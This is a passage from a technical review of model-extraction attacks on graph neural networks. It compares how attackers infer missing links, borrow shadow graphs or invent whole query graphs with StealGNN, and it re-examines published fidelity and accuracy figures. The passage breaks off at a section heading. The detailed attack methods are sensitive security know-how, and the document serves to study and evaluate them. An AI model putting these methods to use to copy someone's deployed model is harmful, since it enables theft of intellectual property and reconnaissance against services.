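(α/2n²) Σ Aᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − (β/n) Σ log dᵢ + (γ/n²) Σ Aᵢⱼ²

- The α term rewards smoothness by charging more for links between unlike nodes. Documents 1 and 2 differ in two words and documents 2 and 3 in six, so a link between 2 and 3 costs three times as much.
- The β term keeps the graph connected. dᵢ is the total weight of node i's links, and the penalty grows without limit as dᵢ approaches zero. Without this term, the cheapest graph would have no links.
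- The γ term discourages a large number of heavy links, which keeps the graph sparse.

Chen and colleagues chose α, β and γ separately for each dataset and often set one or two of them to zero.

The results below are for the three datasets without graphs:

| Method | Wine | Cancer | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on a kNN graph | 95.9% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| IDGL without repeated rounds | 97.2% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
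| IDGL without the penalty | 97.3% | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| Full IDGL | 97.8% | 95.1% | 93.1% |

Chen and colleagues call the benefit of repeated rounds significant, but here it is 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as large as the variation between runs. The kNN baseline also differs between papers. Franceschi and colleagues got 91.3% on Digits with a GCN on a kNN graph, and using that result as the baseline would halve IDGL's advantage. Chen and colleagues gave IDGL the real links in their tests on Cora and Citeseer, so their paper doesn't show how well it works on a citation graph with all the links missing, which is closer to what Shen and colleagues need it for.

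For the Type II attacks, Shen and colleagues start from a kNN graph with k = 24, use eight heads, and compute the embeddings with a two-layer GraphSAGE. Their cutoff ε of 0.99 would link only near-identical documents if applied to raw word lists, but training can make the embeddings of nodes in the same class point in almost the same direction. The final graph need not contain any of the links in the kNN graph.

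IDGL learns far fewer parameters than LDS: on Cora, it adds 5,796 similarity weights to the GCN, while LDS adds millions of probabilities. The weights also apply to new nodes, so IDGL works in the inductive setting. But it still computes a similarity for every pair of nodes, so its time and memory grow with the square of the number of nodes. IDGL took 237 seconds to train on Cora. On Citeseer it took 563 seconds, compared with 585 for LDS, and on Pubmed it ran out of memory.

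Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing each node only with a random sample of nodes, called anchors. The more two nodes resemble the same anchors, the stronger the inferred link between them. With 700 anchors, the method makes about 14 million comparisons on Pubmed, and training took 323 seconds. Using too few anchors can greatly reduce accuracy. On Cora, average accuracy fell from 84% with 1,000 anchors to 59% with 400, even when the inferred links were combined with the real ones.

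### Where would an attacker get the labels?

LDS needs two separate sets of labelled nodes, one for learning the weights and another for learning the links. *Gradient scarcity with Bilevel Optimization for Graph Learning* (2023) sets up bilevel graph learning in the same way. IDGL can learn its links and weights from a single set, but Chen and colleagues used additional labels, including 500 on Cora, to choose settings such as λ, η and ε.

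Which nodes have labels also matters. A two-layer GCN reaches only two links away, so LDS gets no information about whether to link two nodes that are both far from any labelled node. IDGL has less trouble with this because all pairs share the same similarity weights. *SLAPS* (2021) presents a method that depends less on labels because it adds self-supervision (training on a task built from the data itself), but it still uses labels for classification.

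For some tasks, an attacker could find labels in public data or assign them by hand. For example, the subject of a scientific paper is usually clear from its abstract. Labelling is much harder for credit risk, where the correct answer depends on whether a customer later repays a loan. A stolen model would be most useful in such cases, because the attacker can't easily train one independently.

The remaining source of labels is the target model. In Wu and colleagues' Attack-1, the attacker uses the target's predictions as labels and can collect them before it has any links. Every node it holds then has a label, so no pair of nodes is too far from a labelled node. Some of the predictions are wrong, but an attacker who wants high fidelity needs to copy the target's mistakes anyway. An attacker using LDS still has to divide the predictions between the inner and outer loops, which leaves fewer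 for each.

When the client supplies the graph, an attacker that uses the target's predictions as labels needs them to learn the links, but has to submit a graph to get them. It could send a kNN graph, learn better links from the predictions and then query the same nodes again, but this doubles the number of node queries. The first predictions would also depend on the guessed links. If the attacker links documents 1 and 2, the target mixes their features and becomes more likely to put them in the same class. The shared class would then count as evidence for the link during structure learning, even if the link was spurious. Sending the nodes without links avoids this, but the predictions may be less accurate.

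Shen and colleagues avoid the circular problem by assuming the attacker already has the labels. They mention that IDGL could be trained on another task, such as predicting links, but leave this to future work.

### Useful links and true links

LDS and IDGL are trained to find links that improve classification, not to recover real links. The links that help are usually between nodes of the same class. Franceschi and colleagues gave LDS a quarter of Cora's links and examined the link probabilities it learned for a few papers in the dataset. On average, links to papers in the same class were 10 to 100 times as probable as other links. Real links that they had removed often received higher probabilities too, but they concluded that capturing a "useful distribution" seemed to matter more than picking exact links. Chen and colleagues also found that IDGL mostly formed links within classes.

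A graph that improves the classifier can leave out real links. In the IDGL example, the weight of the word c rose because documents 1 and 3 shared a class. If they belonged to different classes, training would tend to lower the weight. If it fell to half its original value, the cosine between the two documents would be 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the graph would omit the real citation between them, even though the classifier might improve.

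*SLAPS* describes two graphs on the same nodes that have no links in common, although in each, 80% of links join nodes of the same class. It argues that comparing learned links with the original ones may therefore not be sensible. That is reasonable for someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but the original links still matter to an attacker when the server holds the graph.

Wu and colleagues checked their generated graphs by comparing degree distributions, which show how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. A matching degree distribution is weak evidence that an attack has reconstructed the graph. In the four-document example, the real graph 2–1–3–4 and the graph 1–4–2–3 both have two nodes with one link and two nodes with two links, but they have no links in common.

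The starting graph in a Type II attack must contain many false links. Shen and colleagues' version of Citeseer has 4,230 papers and 5,358 links, and their query graph is a random 30% of the papers, or 1,269. Only links between two sampled papers remain, which is about 480. A kNN graph of these papers with k = 24 has at least 24 × 1,269 / 2 = 15,228 links. Even if it included every real link, about 97% of its links would be false.

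When the server holds the graph, false links can bias the surrogate's weights, as in the earlier regression example. The main drawback of false links in a graph supplied by the client is that they may make the queries less informative. For example, if the learned links join only nodes of the same class, the attacker never sees the target's output for a node whose neighbours belong to several classes. The surrogate may then copy the target poorly on such nodes in real graphs.

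### When do similar features fail to reveal links?

*GSLB* compares methods on datasets with the graph removed. The second column of the table gives the original graph's edge homophily, the share of links that join nodes of the same class. Actor, Texas and Wisconsin have weak homophily.

| Dataset | Edge homophily | Ordinary network, no links | GCN on a kNN graph | LDS | SLAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
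| Cora | 0.81 | 58.6% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 59.5% | 68.3% | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 73.0% | 69.2% | out of memory | 74.5% |
| Actor | 0.22 | 35.5% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 37.2% |
| Wisconsin | 0.18 | 84.7% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Texas | 0.06 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 70.2% | 79.2% |

On Cora and Citeseer, inferred links raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points. On Texas, the network that ignored links was 10 points more accurate than LDS, although results there varied by 5 or 6 points between runs.

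Weak homophily is a bigger problem for an attacker than these scores suggest. In a payment network, for example, fraudsters may deal mostly with victims and rarely with each other. A kNN graph would link fraudsters to fraudsters, so its links would be systematically wrong, and a smoothness penalty would make this worse. A classifier might still work well on such a graph, because grouping similar accounts helps separate the classes. But a target that had learned to recognise fraudsters by their dissimilar neighbours would behave very differently from a surrogate trained on those links.

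Node features may not reveal the links even in a strongly homophilic graph. Pubmed's real links are almost as homophilic as Cora's, but using a kNN graph on Pubmed lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points. For a kNN graph to help an attacker, nodes with similar features must tend to share a class or a real link. Edge homophily doesn't measure this, and an attacker who lacks the links can't calculate it.

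Making the learned graph more homophilic does not reliably improve accuracy. *OpenGSL* (2023), another benchmark, found a significant positive correlation between accuracy and the homophily of learned links on only two datasets, BlogCatalog and Flickr. One explanation it offers is that GNNs can use some patterns of links between classes, and structure learning may destroy these patterns.

*Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that most structure-learning methods are unnecessary, after adding structure learning to standard GNNs and removing it from leading methods that include it. It also argues that averaging vectors over links computed from those same vectors adds no information about the classes. In the four-document example, anyone with the word sets can calculate all six cosines, so the resulting graph contains no new information.

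This argument is hard to dispute as a claim about information, but it doesn't rule out the gains on Cora. A network with only 140 labelled papers may not make full use of their features, and averaging each paper with similar unlabelled ones can help it generalise. LDS also uses validation labels to choose its links, so its graph doesn't depend only on the features. The benefit may be smaller for an attacker who has a label for every query node, as in Attack-1 and Type II, because with those labels a network that ignores links could learn more from the features.

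## How closely do copies built on inferred or borrowed links match the target?

Wu and colleagues found that attackers who had to infer the links lost 3 to 9 percentage points of fidelity when the service answered from its own links. When the attacker supplied the links, Shen and colleagues found that inferring them often did not reduce fidelity. Some copies built on inferred links even matched the target better than copies built on real ones.

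### When the service answers from its own links

Wu and colleagues attacked two-layer GCNs with 16 hidden units, trained on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The attacker held about 25% of the nodes and queried each of them, receiving a hard label for each. Each graph's test set had 1,000 nodes.

In Attack-0, the attacker knows the links up to two steps away from its nodes, but not the features of the neighbours it doesn't hold. It fills in those features with a weighted average of those of nearby nodes it does hold. Filling in features for direct neighbours raised fidelity by 1 to 3 points, but extending this to neighbours two steps away lowered it slightly. In Attack-1, the attacker knows no links and infers them with LDS.

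Each cell in the table gives fidelity first, then accuracy.

| Surrogate | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0, known links | 89.6% / 79.9% | 84.8% / 68.4% | 89.0% / 73.6% |
| Attack-1, links inferred by LDS | 82.5% / 79.8% | 75.4% / 70.8% | 85.7% / 75.1% |
| Ordinary network, no links | 59.0% / 57.7% | 63.2% / 59.6% | 76.1% / 72.7% |
| Accuracy of the target | 81.6% | 71.3% | 80.0% |

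The missing links reduced fidelity but not accuracy. On Citeseer and Pubmed, Attack-1 was the more accurate of the two attacks. A thief would lose little by inferring the links, but the lower fidelity matters to an attacker on reconnaissance, who needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

The published figures put limits on how many mistakes each surrogate copied. Let t be the target's accuracy, s the surrogate's accuracy and f the fidelity. If s is no higher than t, the share of test papers on which both models give the same wrong label lies between

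f − s and (1 + f − t − s) / 2

The lower limit holds because both models are right on at most s of the papers, so any agreement beyond that must be on wrong labels. The upper limit holds because the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, and they disagree on only 1 − f of the papers.

For Attack-0 on Cora, the surrogate repeated the target's mistakes on at least 0.896 − 0.799 = 9.7% and at most (1 + 0.896 − 0.816 − 0.799) / 2 = 14.1% of the test papers. The target was wrong on 18.4%, so the surrogate copied between 53% and 76% of its mistakes. For Attack-1, the same calculation gives between 15% and 57%. The ranges overlap slightly, but the surrogate probably copied many fewer mistakes when the attacker had to infer the links.

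Comparing Attack-1 with the ordinary network may overstate how useful the inferred links are. Wu and colleagues don't say which labels they used to train the ordinary network, but its accuracy on all three datasets is within about a point of what the GSLB benchmark reports for one trained on the small standard training sets, such as 140 papers for Cora. If Wu and colleagues used the same sets, their ordinary network had far fewer labels than Attack-1, which had the target's answers for roughly 680 Cora papers.

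The models may also have been tested with different information, because a GCN surrogate, unlike the ordinary network, needs links to make predictions. PyGIP, an open-source library that re-implements these attacks, evaluates Attack-1's surrogate on the original target graph, which suggests that the surrogate receives the real links during testing. If the original experiments did the same, part of the surrogate's advantage over the ordinary network came from links that the attacker doesn't have. A fairer baseline would be a GCN trained on the queried nodes without links and tested with the same links as the other surrogates.

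### Borrowing another graph

In Attack-3, the attacker trains a GCN on a shadow graph instead of inferring links. The training uses the shadow graph's features, its real links and some of its true class labels. The shadow graph and the target's graph describe their nodes with the same list of features, so the trained weight matrices have the right dimensions for both. The attacker can then use the trained network as its surrogate without querying the target.

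To create shadow graphs, Wu and colleagues divided each citation network into communities, groups of papers with many links among themselves. They gave some communities to the target's owner and the rest to the attacker. On Cora, the owner got 1,408 papers and the attacker 1,300. They also report 1,408 papers for Pubmed and call this about 50% of the graph, but Pubmed has 19,717 papers, so one of the figures must be wrong.

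Attack-5 adds queries:

1. The attacker queries about 10% of the nodes in the target's graph.
2. It infers the links between these nodes with LDS, as in Attack-1.
3. It puts the result beside the shadow graph as a separate component, with no links between the two, so that they don't interfere with each other.
4. It trains one GCN on both components, using the target's answers as labels in one and the true labels in the other.

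Attack-4 is the same except that the attacker knows the links around its queried nodes. As before, each cell gives fidelity and then accuracy.

| Surrogate | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-3, shadow graph only | 79.0% / 80.9% | 71.4% / 69.2% | 81.8% / 79.9% |
| Attack-5, plus nodes with inferred links | 80.7% / 83.2% | 72.7% / 69.9% | 81.8% / 79.9% |
| Attack-4, plus nodes with known links | 79.0% / 80.1% | 73.6% / 70.8% | 83.7% / 80.0% |
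| Accuracy of the target | 81.6% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Attack-3 is accurate because the attacker, like the owner, has real papers and citations from the same field, with true labels. The attacker is in effect training a competing model. On Cora, Attack-5's surrogate was more accurate than the target.

Fidelity is lower because the shadow graph contains no information about the target's mistakes. On Cora, Attack-3 copied at most 45% of them and possibly none. Still, the two models were wrong on some of the same papers. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been right on 0.816 × 0.809 = 66% of papers and both wrong on 3.5%, so they would have agreed on at most 70%. They agreed on 79%, presumably because some papers are hard to classify for any model trained on this kind of data.

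A larger shadow graph made the surrogate more accurate, but its fidelity to the target levelled off. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the target being transductive. A simpler explanation is that the extra shadow data helps the surrogate learn the task but contains no information about the target. If so, fidelity would level off for an inductive target too.

Querying the target as well raised fidelity by at most 2.2 points. On Cora, Attack-5 adds only about 140 queried papers to a shadow graph of 1,300, so the surrogate still learns mostly from the shadow graph. The missing links also matter less, because a good shadow graph already gives the attacker real examples of how neighbours affect a node's class. Attack-5's fidelity was at most 2 points below Attack-4's, and on Cora it was higher.

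Attack-1 had higher fidelity than Attack-5 on all three datasets, but it also used answers for a larger share of the nodes and was tested against a different target, trained on the whole graph. The results therefore don't show whether inferring links is better than borrowing a graph.

### When the attacker supplies the links

Shen and colleagues used six datasets: the citation graphs DBLP, Pubmed and Citeseer, the co-author graph Coauthor Physics, the ACM graph of papers with shared authors, and Amazon Photo, which links products that people buy together. They trained GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE models as targets. They repeated each experiment five times with a new random split of the nodes, using 20% to train the target, 30% for queries and 50% for testing.

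The table shows fidelity when the target returned posteriors and the surrogate was a GraphSAGE network. Type I attackers know the links between their query nodes, and Type II attackers infer them with IDGL.

| Dataset | Target | Type I, known links | Type II, inferred links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GIN | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer | GraphSAGE | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Pubmed | GAT | 89.8% | 89.7% |
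| Coauthor Physics | GraphSAGE | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Amazon Photo | GraphSAGE | 91.6% | 93.1% |
| Amazon Photo | GIN | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Amazon Photo | GAT | 93.1% | 89.0% |

Type II had higher fidelity in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and target, and its average across all 18 was 0.7 points higher. Most of the differences are about as small as the variation between runs, but the 5.6-point gain on Citeseer with a GIN target and the 4.1-point loss on Amazon Photo with a GAT target are several times larger than that variation.

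When the target returned embeddings, the average difference in fidelity between attacks with known links (Type I) and attacks with inferred links (Type II) was close to zero. The largest difference was on Amazon Photo with a GIN target, where fidelity fell from 84.6% with known links to 73.4% with inferred ones. However, the result with inferred links varied by almost 12 points between runs, so the attack may have worked well in some runs and badly in others.

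Receiving t-SNE projections instead of posteriors lowered fidelity much more than lacking the real links did. With projections, which give only two coordinates per node, Type II fidelity ranged from 64% on Amazon Photo to 95% on ACM. On Citeseer with a GAT target, it was 68% with projections and 90% with posteriors. Type I attacks, which had the real links, reached a similar fidelity of 67% with projections.

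To find out whether the method of inferring links matters, Shen and colleagues compared three methods on Citeseer, with a GAT target that returned embeddings:

| Links in the query graph | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 41.1% |
| k-nearest-neighbour graph | 73.7% |
| Learned by IDGL | 87.9% |
| Real links (Type I) | 87.7% |

The choice of links matters, even though the target computes its answers from whatever links the attacker sends. But the comparison favours IDGL. The random and nearest-neighbour graphs averaged 24 links per node, while the real query graph averages fewer than one. A nearest-neighbour graph with two or three links per node might have done better. IDGL could also use the query nodes' class labels to drop unhelpful links.

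The comparison doesn't include a query graph with no links, so it is unclear how much of IDGL's success comes from the links it finds and how much from avoiding the harm of bad links.

### Why can missing links cost nothing?

Shen and colleagues suggest that real graphs are noisy. Some links may be missing or wrong because of errors in data collection, and even correct links may not be the most useful for classification. IDGL chooses links that help separate the classes, so its graph may be better for classification than the original. Chen and colleagues had earlier explained IDGL's success in ordinary classification the same way.

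This explains why a surrogate might become more accurate, but not directly why it would agree with the target more often. If IDGL's links join papers of the same class, the target's answers for the query graph should be clearer and more often correct, so a surrogate trained on them becomes more accurate. Its agreement with the target probably rises too because these targets are right on most nodes.

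A second explanation, which Shen and colleagues don't give, is that the Type I attacker has real links but very few of them. The paper defines the query graph as the query nodes and the links between them, and extracts each node's neighbourhood from that graph alone. The attacker therefore has a link only if both of its nodes are in the random 30%, which happens with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

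Pubmed has 44,324 links, which the study lists as 88,648 because it counts each one in both directions. About 4,000 of these links connect two of the 5,915 query nodes. The average paper has 4.5 links in the full graph but only about 1.3 in the query graph. A paper with four links has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of losing all of them. On Citeseer, the roughly 480 remaining links can connect at most 960 of the 1,269 papers, so at least about a quarter have no neighbours.

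If this matters, known links should help more on denser graphs, where more of them remain. The table below compares four of the datasets. The last column shows the change in fidelity from Type I to Type II when the target returns posteriors, averaged over the three targets. The numbers of links per node come from Zhao and colleagues, except for Citeseer, because Shen and colleagues used a different version of that dataset.

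| Dataset | Links per node, full graph | Links per node, query graph | Change with inferred links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.5 | 0.8 | +2.8 points |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 1.3 | +0.3 points |
| Coauthor Physics | 14.4 | 4.3 | +0.6 points |
| Amazon Photo | 32.1 | 9.6 | −1.2 points |

Inferred links helped most on the sparsest graph and hurt only on the densest. This pattern fits the arithmetic, but four datasets are too few to confirm it, and results differed considerably across the three targets on Amazon Photo.

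The target may also have learned to rely less on neighbours than a target used in practice would. If its training graph was cut in the same way, a random 20% of the nodes would keep only 4% of the links. On Pubmed, that would leave about 1,800 links among 3,943 papers, so each paper would have an average of 0.9 links. Mistakes about links would then do less damage to a copy.

Thin graphs can't be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues also ran Attack-0 without any invented neighbours, apparently using only the queried nodes and the links between them. A random quarter of the nodes keeps about 6% of the links, so on Cora this leaves roughly 340 links among 677 papers, and each paper has about one link on average. Fidelity was 86.9% with these few real links, compared with 82.5% with a whole graph of inferred ones.

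The earlier regression example illustrates the likely reason. In Attack-1, the service held the graph, so the links LDS adds did not affect the target's answers, whereas a Type II target uses exactly the links the attacker sends. But the two sets of experiments also differ in their targets, labels and link-inference methods, so isolating the effect would require running the same attack on the same target in both settings.

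### How much do the test conditions matter?

Shen and colleagues describe link inference only for the query graph, so their surrogates probably used the real links between test nodes. If so, their scores measure how well the attacker learned the target's weights, but an attacker without links would have to infer them again whenever it used the copy on new nodes. Neither group reports how a surrogate performs with links inferred this way. It could perform much worse on a graph where links are hard to infer from features.

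Type II attackers also have the true labels for all their query nodes, which makes the results hard to interpret. Some surrogates were more accurate than their targets, which could be because of the labels the attacker already had. On Amazon Photo, a Type I surrogate trained on a GIN target's embeddings reached 89.0%, against 85.6% for the target. On Coauthor Physics, a Type II surrogate reached 95.5%, against 95.3% for the GIN target.

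Shen and colleagues also compare their Type I attacks with Attack-3 on Pubmed. Fidelity was 90% to 92% for the Type I attacks, which query the target, and 82% for Attack-3. They take this as evidence that querying the target helps. But their targets were right on more than 90% of test nodes, whereas Attack-3's target was right on about 81%. Two accurate models often agree even if neither has learned from the other, so part of the difference in fidelity comes from the targets' accuracy.

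The same problem affects comparisons between Type I and Type II, since accuracy and fidelity were as closely correlated in the Type II results (0.97 to 0.99) as when the attacker knew the links. Agreement on the nodes that the target gets wrong would be a more useful measure for reconnaissance, but neither group reports it. For a GraphSAGE target on Coauthor Physics, the published figures give a lower limit on this agreement. The Type II surrogate had a fidelity of 97.6% and an accuracy of 95.4%, so the two models gave the same wrong answer on at least 2.2% of nodes. The target was wrong on 4.4%, which means the surrogate copied at least half of its mistakes.

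All of these graphs also suit methods that link similar nodes. Zhao and colleagues report edge homophily values of 0.80 for Pubmed, 0.83 for Amazon Photo and 0.93 for Coauthor Physics. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested a graph in which most links join nodes of different classes.

### Have other researchers repeated the results?

*GraphIP-Bench* is the broadest test so far. Zhao and colleagues re-implemented Attacks 0 to 5 and tested them on ten graphs, with three runs each. They also varied the data available to the attacker, and one setting provided real features but no real links. Among attacks that start from real data, the strongest had nearly the same fidelity with features alone as with features and links. This seems to support the idea that missing links reduce fidelity only slightly, and it extends the evidence to seven datasets that Wu and colleagues didn't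 use.

However, fidelity was also nearly the same when the attacker had links but no features. This is surprising because in the original experiments, an attacker with the whole Citeseer graph but no features (Attack-2) reached a fidelity of 60%, compared with 85% for Attack-0. Some of the stability may come from how the software builds its attacks. Zhao and colleagues have integrated their attacks into PyGIP, where Attack-1 reads its links from a prepared file, so withholding the real links might not change what the surrogate receives.

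Other details in PyGIP differ from the original attacks. Its version of Attack-3 queries nodes in the target's graph, although the original never contacts the target. Its version of Attack-5 links queried nodes to shadow nodes with similar features, whereas the original keeps the two graphs separate. In the benchmark's results for Computers, a graph of products sold by Amazon, Attack-3's fidelity rose from 54% to 80% as the number of queried nodes increased, which should not happen in an attack that makes no queries. These results are therefore better seen as tests of related attacks than as exact replications.

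Results on Computers also suggest that Attack-1 can fail on a dense graph. At the largest query budget Zhao and colleagues used, it reached 56% fidelity, while Attack-0 reached 80%. That 24-point gap is much larger than any in the original experiments. But Attack-1's result varied by 13 points between runs, and real links were available in this setting, so it is unclear how much the attack relied on inferred ones.

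The target model on Computers may also have been poor. In the benchmark's defence experiments, a version that returned only its top label was right on 35% of test nodes. Hiding the probabilities doesn't change which label ranks first, so the model must have been inaccurate without the defence too. Fidelity to such a model is weak evidence of how well the attack would copy a useful one.

*Realistic*, another attack in the benchmark, trains a separate model to predict links. It took between 90 and 976 minutes on the seven graphs for which Zhao and colleagues list running times, while most other attacks took a few minutes. At the largest budget, its average fidelity on Computers was 67%, with a standard deviation of 45 points. Three runs would vary that much if two copies matched the target very closely and the third rarely matched it.

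On the benchmark's two heterophilic graphs, the best attacks that start from real data, given real features and links, reached a fidelity of 77% on RomanEmpire (edge homophily 0.29) and at least 93% on AmazonRatings (0.45). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AmazonRatings is easier because its classes are ratings from 1 to 5, so even linked products with different ratings can be fairly similar. Weak homophily therefore doesn't always prevent extraction when the attacker has the real links. It should cause the most trouble when the attacker has to infer the links from features, but these figures don't cover that case.

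Fewer papers have followed up on the inductive attacks. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses Shen and colleagues' method as a baseline and reports higher accuracy and fidelity with fewer queries on all six datasets. The improvement comes from contrastive learning, in which the surrogate learns to recognise altered versions of the same graph, rather than from better link inference.

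## Can the attacker invent the whole graph?

A StealGNN attacker invents both the node features and the links, whereas the attackers in Attack-1 and Type II start from real node features and infer only the links. In Zhuang and colleagues' main experiments, the surrogates agreed with their targets on 93% to 95% of Cora's test papers, about as often as surrogates trained on real data. On a dense graph of Amazon products, they agreed on 73% to 87%. Linking the invented nodes to each other made almost no difference on Cora.

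### From random noise to a trained copy

The method grew out of data-free distillation. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". In the data-free version, the original training data is unavailable, so a third network, the generator, makes up the inputs. Zhuang and colleagues cite two such methods for GNNs, one by Deng and Zhang from 2021 and one from 2022 by a team that included four of StealGNN's authors. Both mainly handle models that classify whole graphs, and both need the teacher's gradients, which show how its output would change if its input changed slightly. An attacker who can only send queries doesn't have these gradients.

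StealGNN works as follows:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, z, from a normal distribution.
2. Feed z into a feature generator, a neural network that outputs a table of features with one row per invented node. The main experiments used 250 nodes.
3. Add links with a structure generator.
4. Send the graph to the target, which returns one hard label per node.
5. Run the surrogate on the same graph and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the target's labels.
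6. Adjust the generator in the opposite direction, so that its graphs make the surrogate and the target disagree more.
7. Repeat with new random numbers, alternating two updates of the generator with five updates of the surrogate.

The surrogate and the generator therefore compete over one quantity:

min over S, max over G of E[ D( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

- G is the generator, and G(z) is the graph it makes from the random numbers z.
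- T is the target and S is the surrogate.
- D measures how much their answers differ. For a single node, it is −log p, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's label.
- E is the average over random draws of z.

Suppose the target puts an invented node in class 2. If the surrogate gives class 2 a probability of 0.9, D is 0.11 and the surrogate has little to learn from this node. If the surrogate gives class 2 a probability of 0.2, D is 1.61. Step 6 pushes the generator towards nodes with a high D. Without that step, the generator might keep producing easy or nearly identical graphs.

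### Three ways to invent the links

Zhuang and colleagues tested three structure generators:

- **Self-loops only.** Every node has a link to itself and to nothing else, so the query is a set of 250 isolated nodes.
- **Cosine threshold.** Two nodes get a link if the cosine similarity of their invented features is above 0.1.
- **Learned matrix.** The attacker treats the adjacency matrix as 250 × 250 = 62,500 adjustable numbers. It removes negative values, averages the matrix with its mirror image so that links run both ways, and rescales the result by the nodes' numbers of links.

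The learned matrix also needs a training signal, so StealGNN borrows a denoising task from SLAPS. The attacker sets some of the invented features to zero and trains a separate GNN to fill them in. Training strengthens the links that help with this task. The finished matrix contains fractions, so the target must accept weighted links unless the attacker rounds the fractions to 0 or 1.

The cosine threshold can produce far more links on some datasets than on others. If two lists of d features are independent and average zero, their cosine is usually within about 1/√d of zero. With Cora's 1,433 features, a cosine above 0.1 is so rare that 250 random nodes would have only two or three links. With 767 features, as in the Amazon graph, they would have about 90 links, and with 128 features about 4,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because a trained generator doesn't produce independent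 features, but they suggest the cosine graphs for Cora may have contained hardly any links.

Zhuang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.005 to 0.11 on Cora and on the Amazon graph. Lower thresholds, which create more links, made the surrogate less accurate. The researchers also say that performance drops sharply above 0.11 because almost no links remain. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the self-loop graph worked well on Cora. Every node has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so a cosine graph with no other links is the same as the self-loop graph.

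### Three ways to train the generator

In step 6, the attacker needs to know how a small change to the invented graph would affect the disagreement between surrogate and target. It can calculate the surrogate's part because it has the surrogate's weights, but it can't do this for the target. Zhuang and colleagues propose three schemes for dealing with this, which they call Type I, II and III attacks. These are unrelated to Shen and colleagues' Type I and Type II.

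**Scheme I** estimates the missing gradient by sending extra queries. The attacker shifts the invented graph by a tiny amount ε in a random direction u, queries the target again, and computes

estimated gradient = d · (L(G + εu) − L(G)) / ε · u

where L is the generator's loss, the negative of the disagreement, and d is the number of dimensions. It averages the estimates from two random directions. With 1,433 features per node, two directions give only a rough estimate.

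Hard labels cause a further problem. A tiny shift rarely changes the predicted class, so the target usually returns the same labels before and after. Zhuang and colleagues first smooth the labels, replacing a 1 and several 0s with, say, 0.9 and several small numbers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because identical labels are still identical after smoothing. L then changes only because the surrogate's output changes, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the target from the extra queries. Scheme I may therefore amount to a noisier version of scheme II for most nodes.

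**Scheme II** uses only the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate is a poor guide to the target early in training but should become a better one as the two models grow more alike.

**Scheme III** trains two surrogates and adjusts the generator to make them disagree. If the surrogates predict different classes for a node, at least one of them differs from the target and can still improve. The generator is adjusted to increase the standard deviation of the two surrogates' predicted probabilities, which is 0.3 if one gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The final copy averages the predictions of both surrogates.

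Zhuang and colleagues conclude that schemes I and II perform about equally well and that scheme III performs best. But averaging two networks often improves predictions regardless of how they were trained, so scheme III's small advantage may not come from better queries. A fairer test would compare scheme III with the average of two surrogates from scheme II.

### How closely do the copies match?

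The experiments used Cora, Pubmed, A-Computers (a graph of products sold by Amazon) and OGB-Arxiv (a citation graph of 169,343 papers in 40 classes). The targets were GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models. Every surrogate in the main results was a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden values. The table shows fidelity for GAT targets under scheme I, averaged over five runs.

| Graphs used as queries | Cora | Pubmed | A-Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
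|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 92.96% | 89.96% | 90.51% | 88.73% |
| Random graphs, untrained generator | 73.70% | 71.79% | 52.29% | 63.52% |
| Invented, self-loops only | 93.09% | 92.09% | 73.48% | 80.26% |
| Invented, cosine threshold | 93.90% | 90.34% | 81.18% | 78.77% |
| Invented, learned matrix | 94.10% | 90.90% | 81.45% | 79.22% |

On Cora and Pubmed, invented graphs worked as well as real ones. On A-Computers, the best of them fell 9 points short of real data, and removing the links lowered the score by another 8 points. On OGB-Arxiv, invented graphs fell at least 8 points short, but the links either made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

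Accuracy follows a similar pattern. On Cora, the GAT target was right on 79.6% of test papers and its scheme I surrogates on about 81%. On A-Computers, the target reached 80.1% and the surrogates only 66% to 71%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that surrogates sometimes beat their targets because invented graphs contain less noise than real data. But the Cora targets learned from only 20 labelled nodes per class. When the researchers used 60% of the nodes for training, no surrogate beat its target. The GCN target for Cora rose to 88.7%, and its best surrogate reached 88.1%.

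The published settings make it hard to attribute the large gap between trained and untrained generators to training. The generator's learning rate is 0.000001, and the optimiser, Adam, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With two steps in each of 100 rounds, a weight would move by only about 0.0002, so the trained generator should be almost the same as the untrained one. Either the actual settings were different or something other than training the generator explains much of the 20-point gain on Cora. Repeating the experiment with the generator frozen and everything else unchanged would help settle the question.

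StealGNN also copied models that predict whether two nodes are linked. On Cora, a GCN target was 89.7% accurate and its surrogates were 89% to 91% accurate, compared with 80% for a surrogate trained on random graphs. On A-Computers, the target reached 93.8% and the surrogates 85% to 87%. Zhuang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how often target and surrogate made the same mistakes. Their GAT figures for Cora are also inconsistent. One table gives the target's accuracy as 84.2%, while the differences listed in another imply 89.7%. The surrogates scored about 89%, so they either matched the target or beat it by about 5 points.

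### Does StealGNN beat Attack-1 when both have real features?

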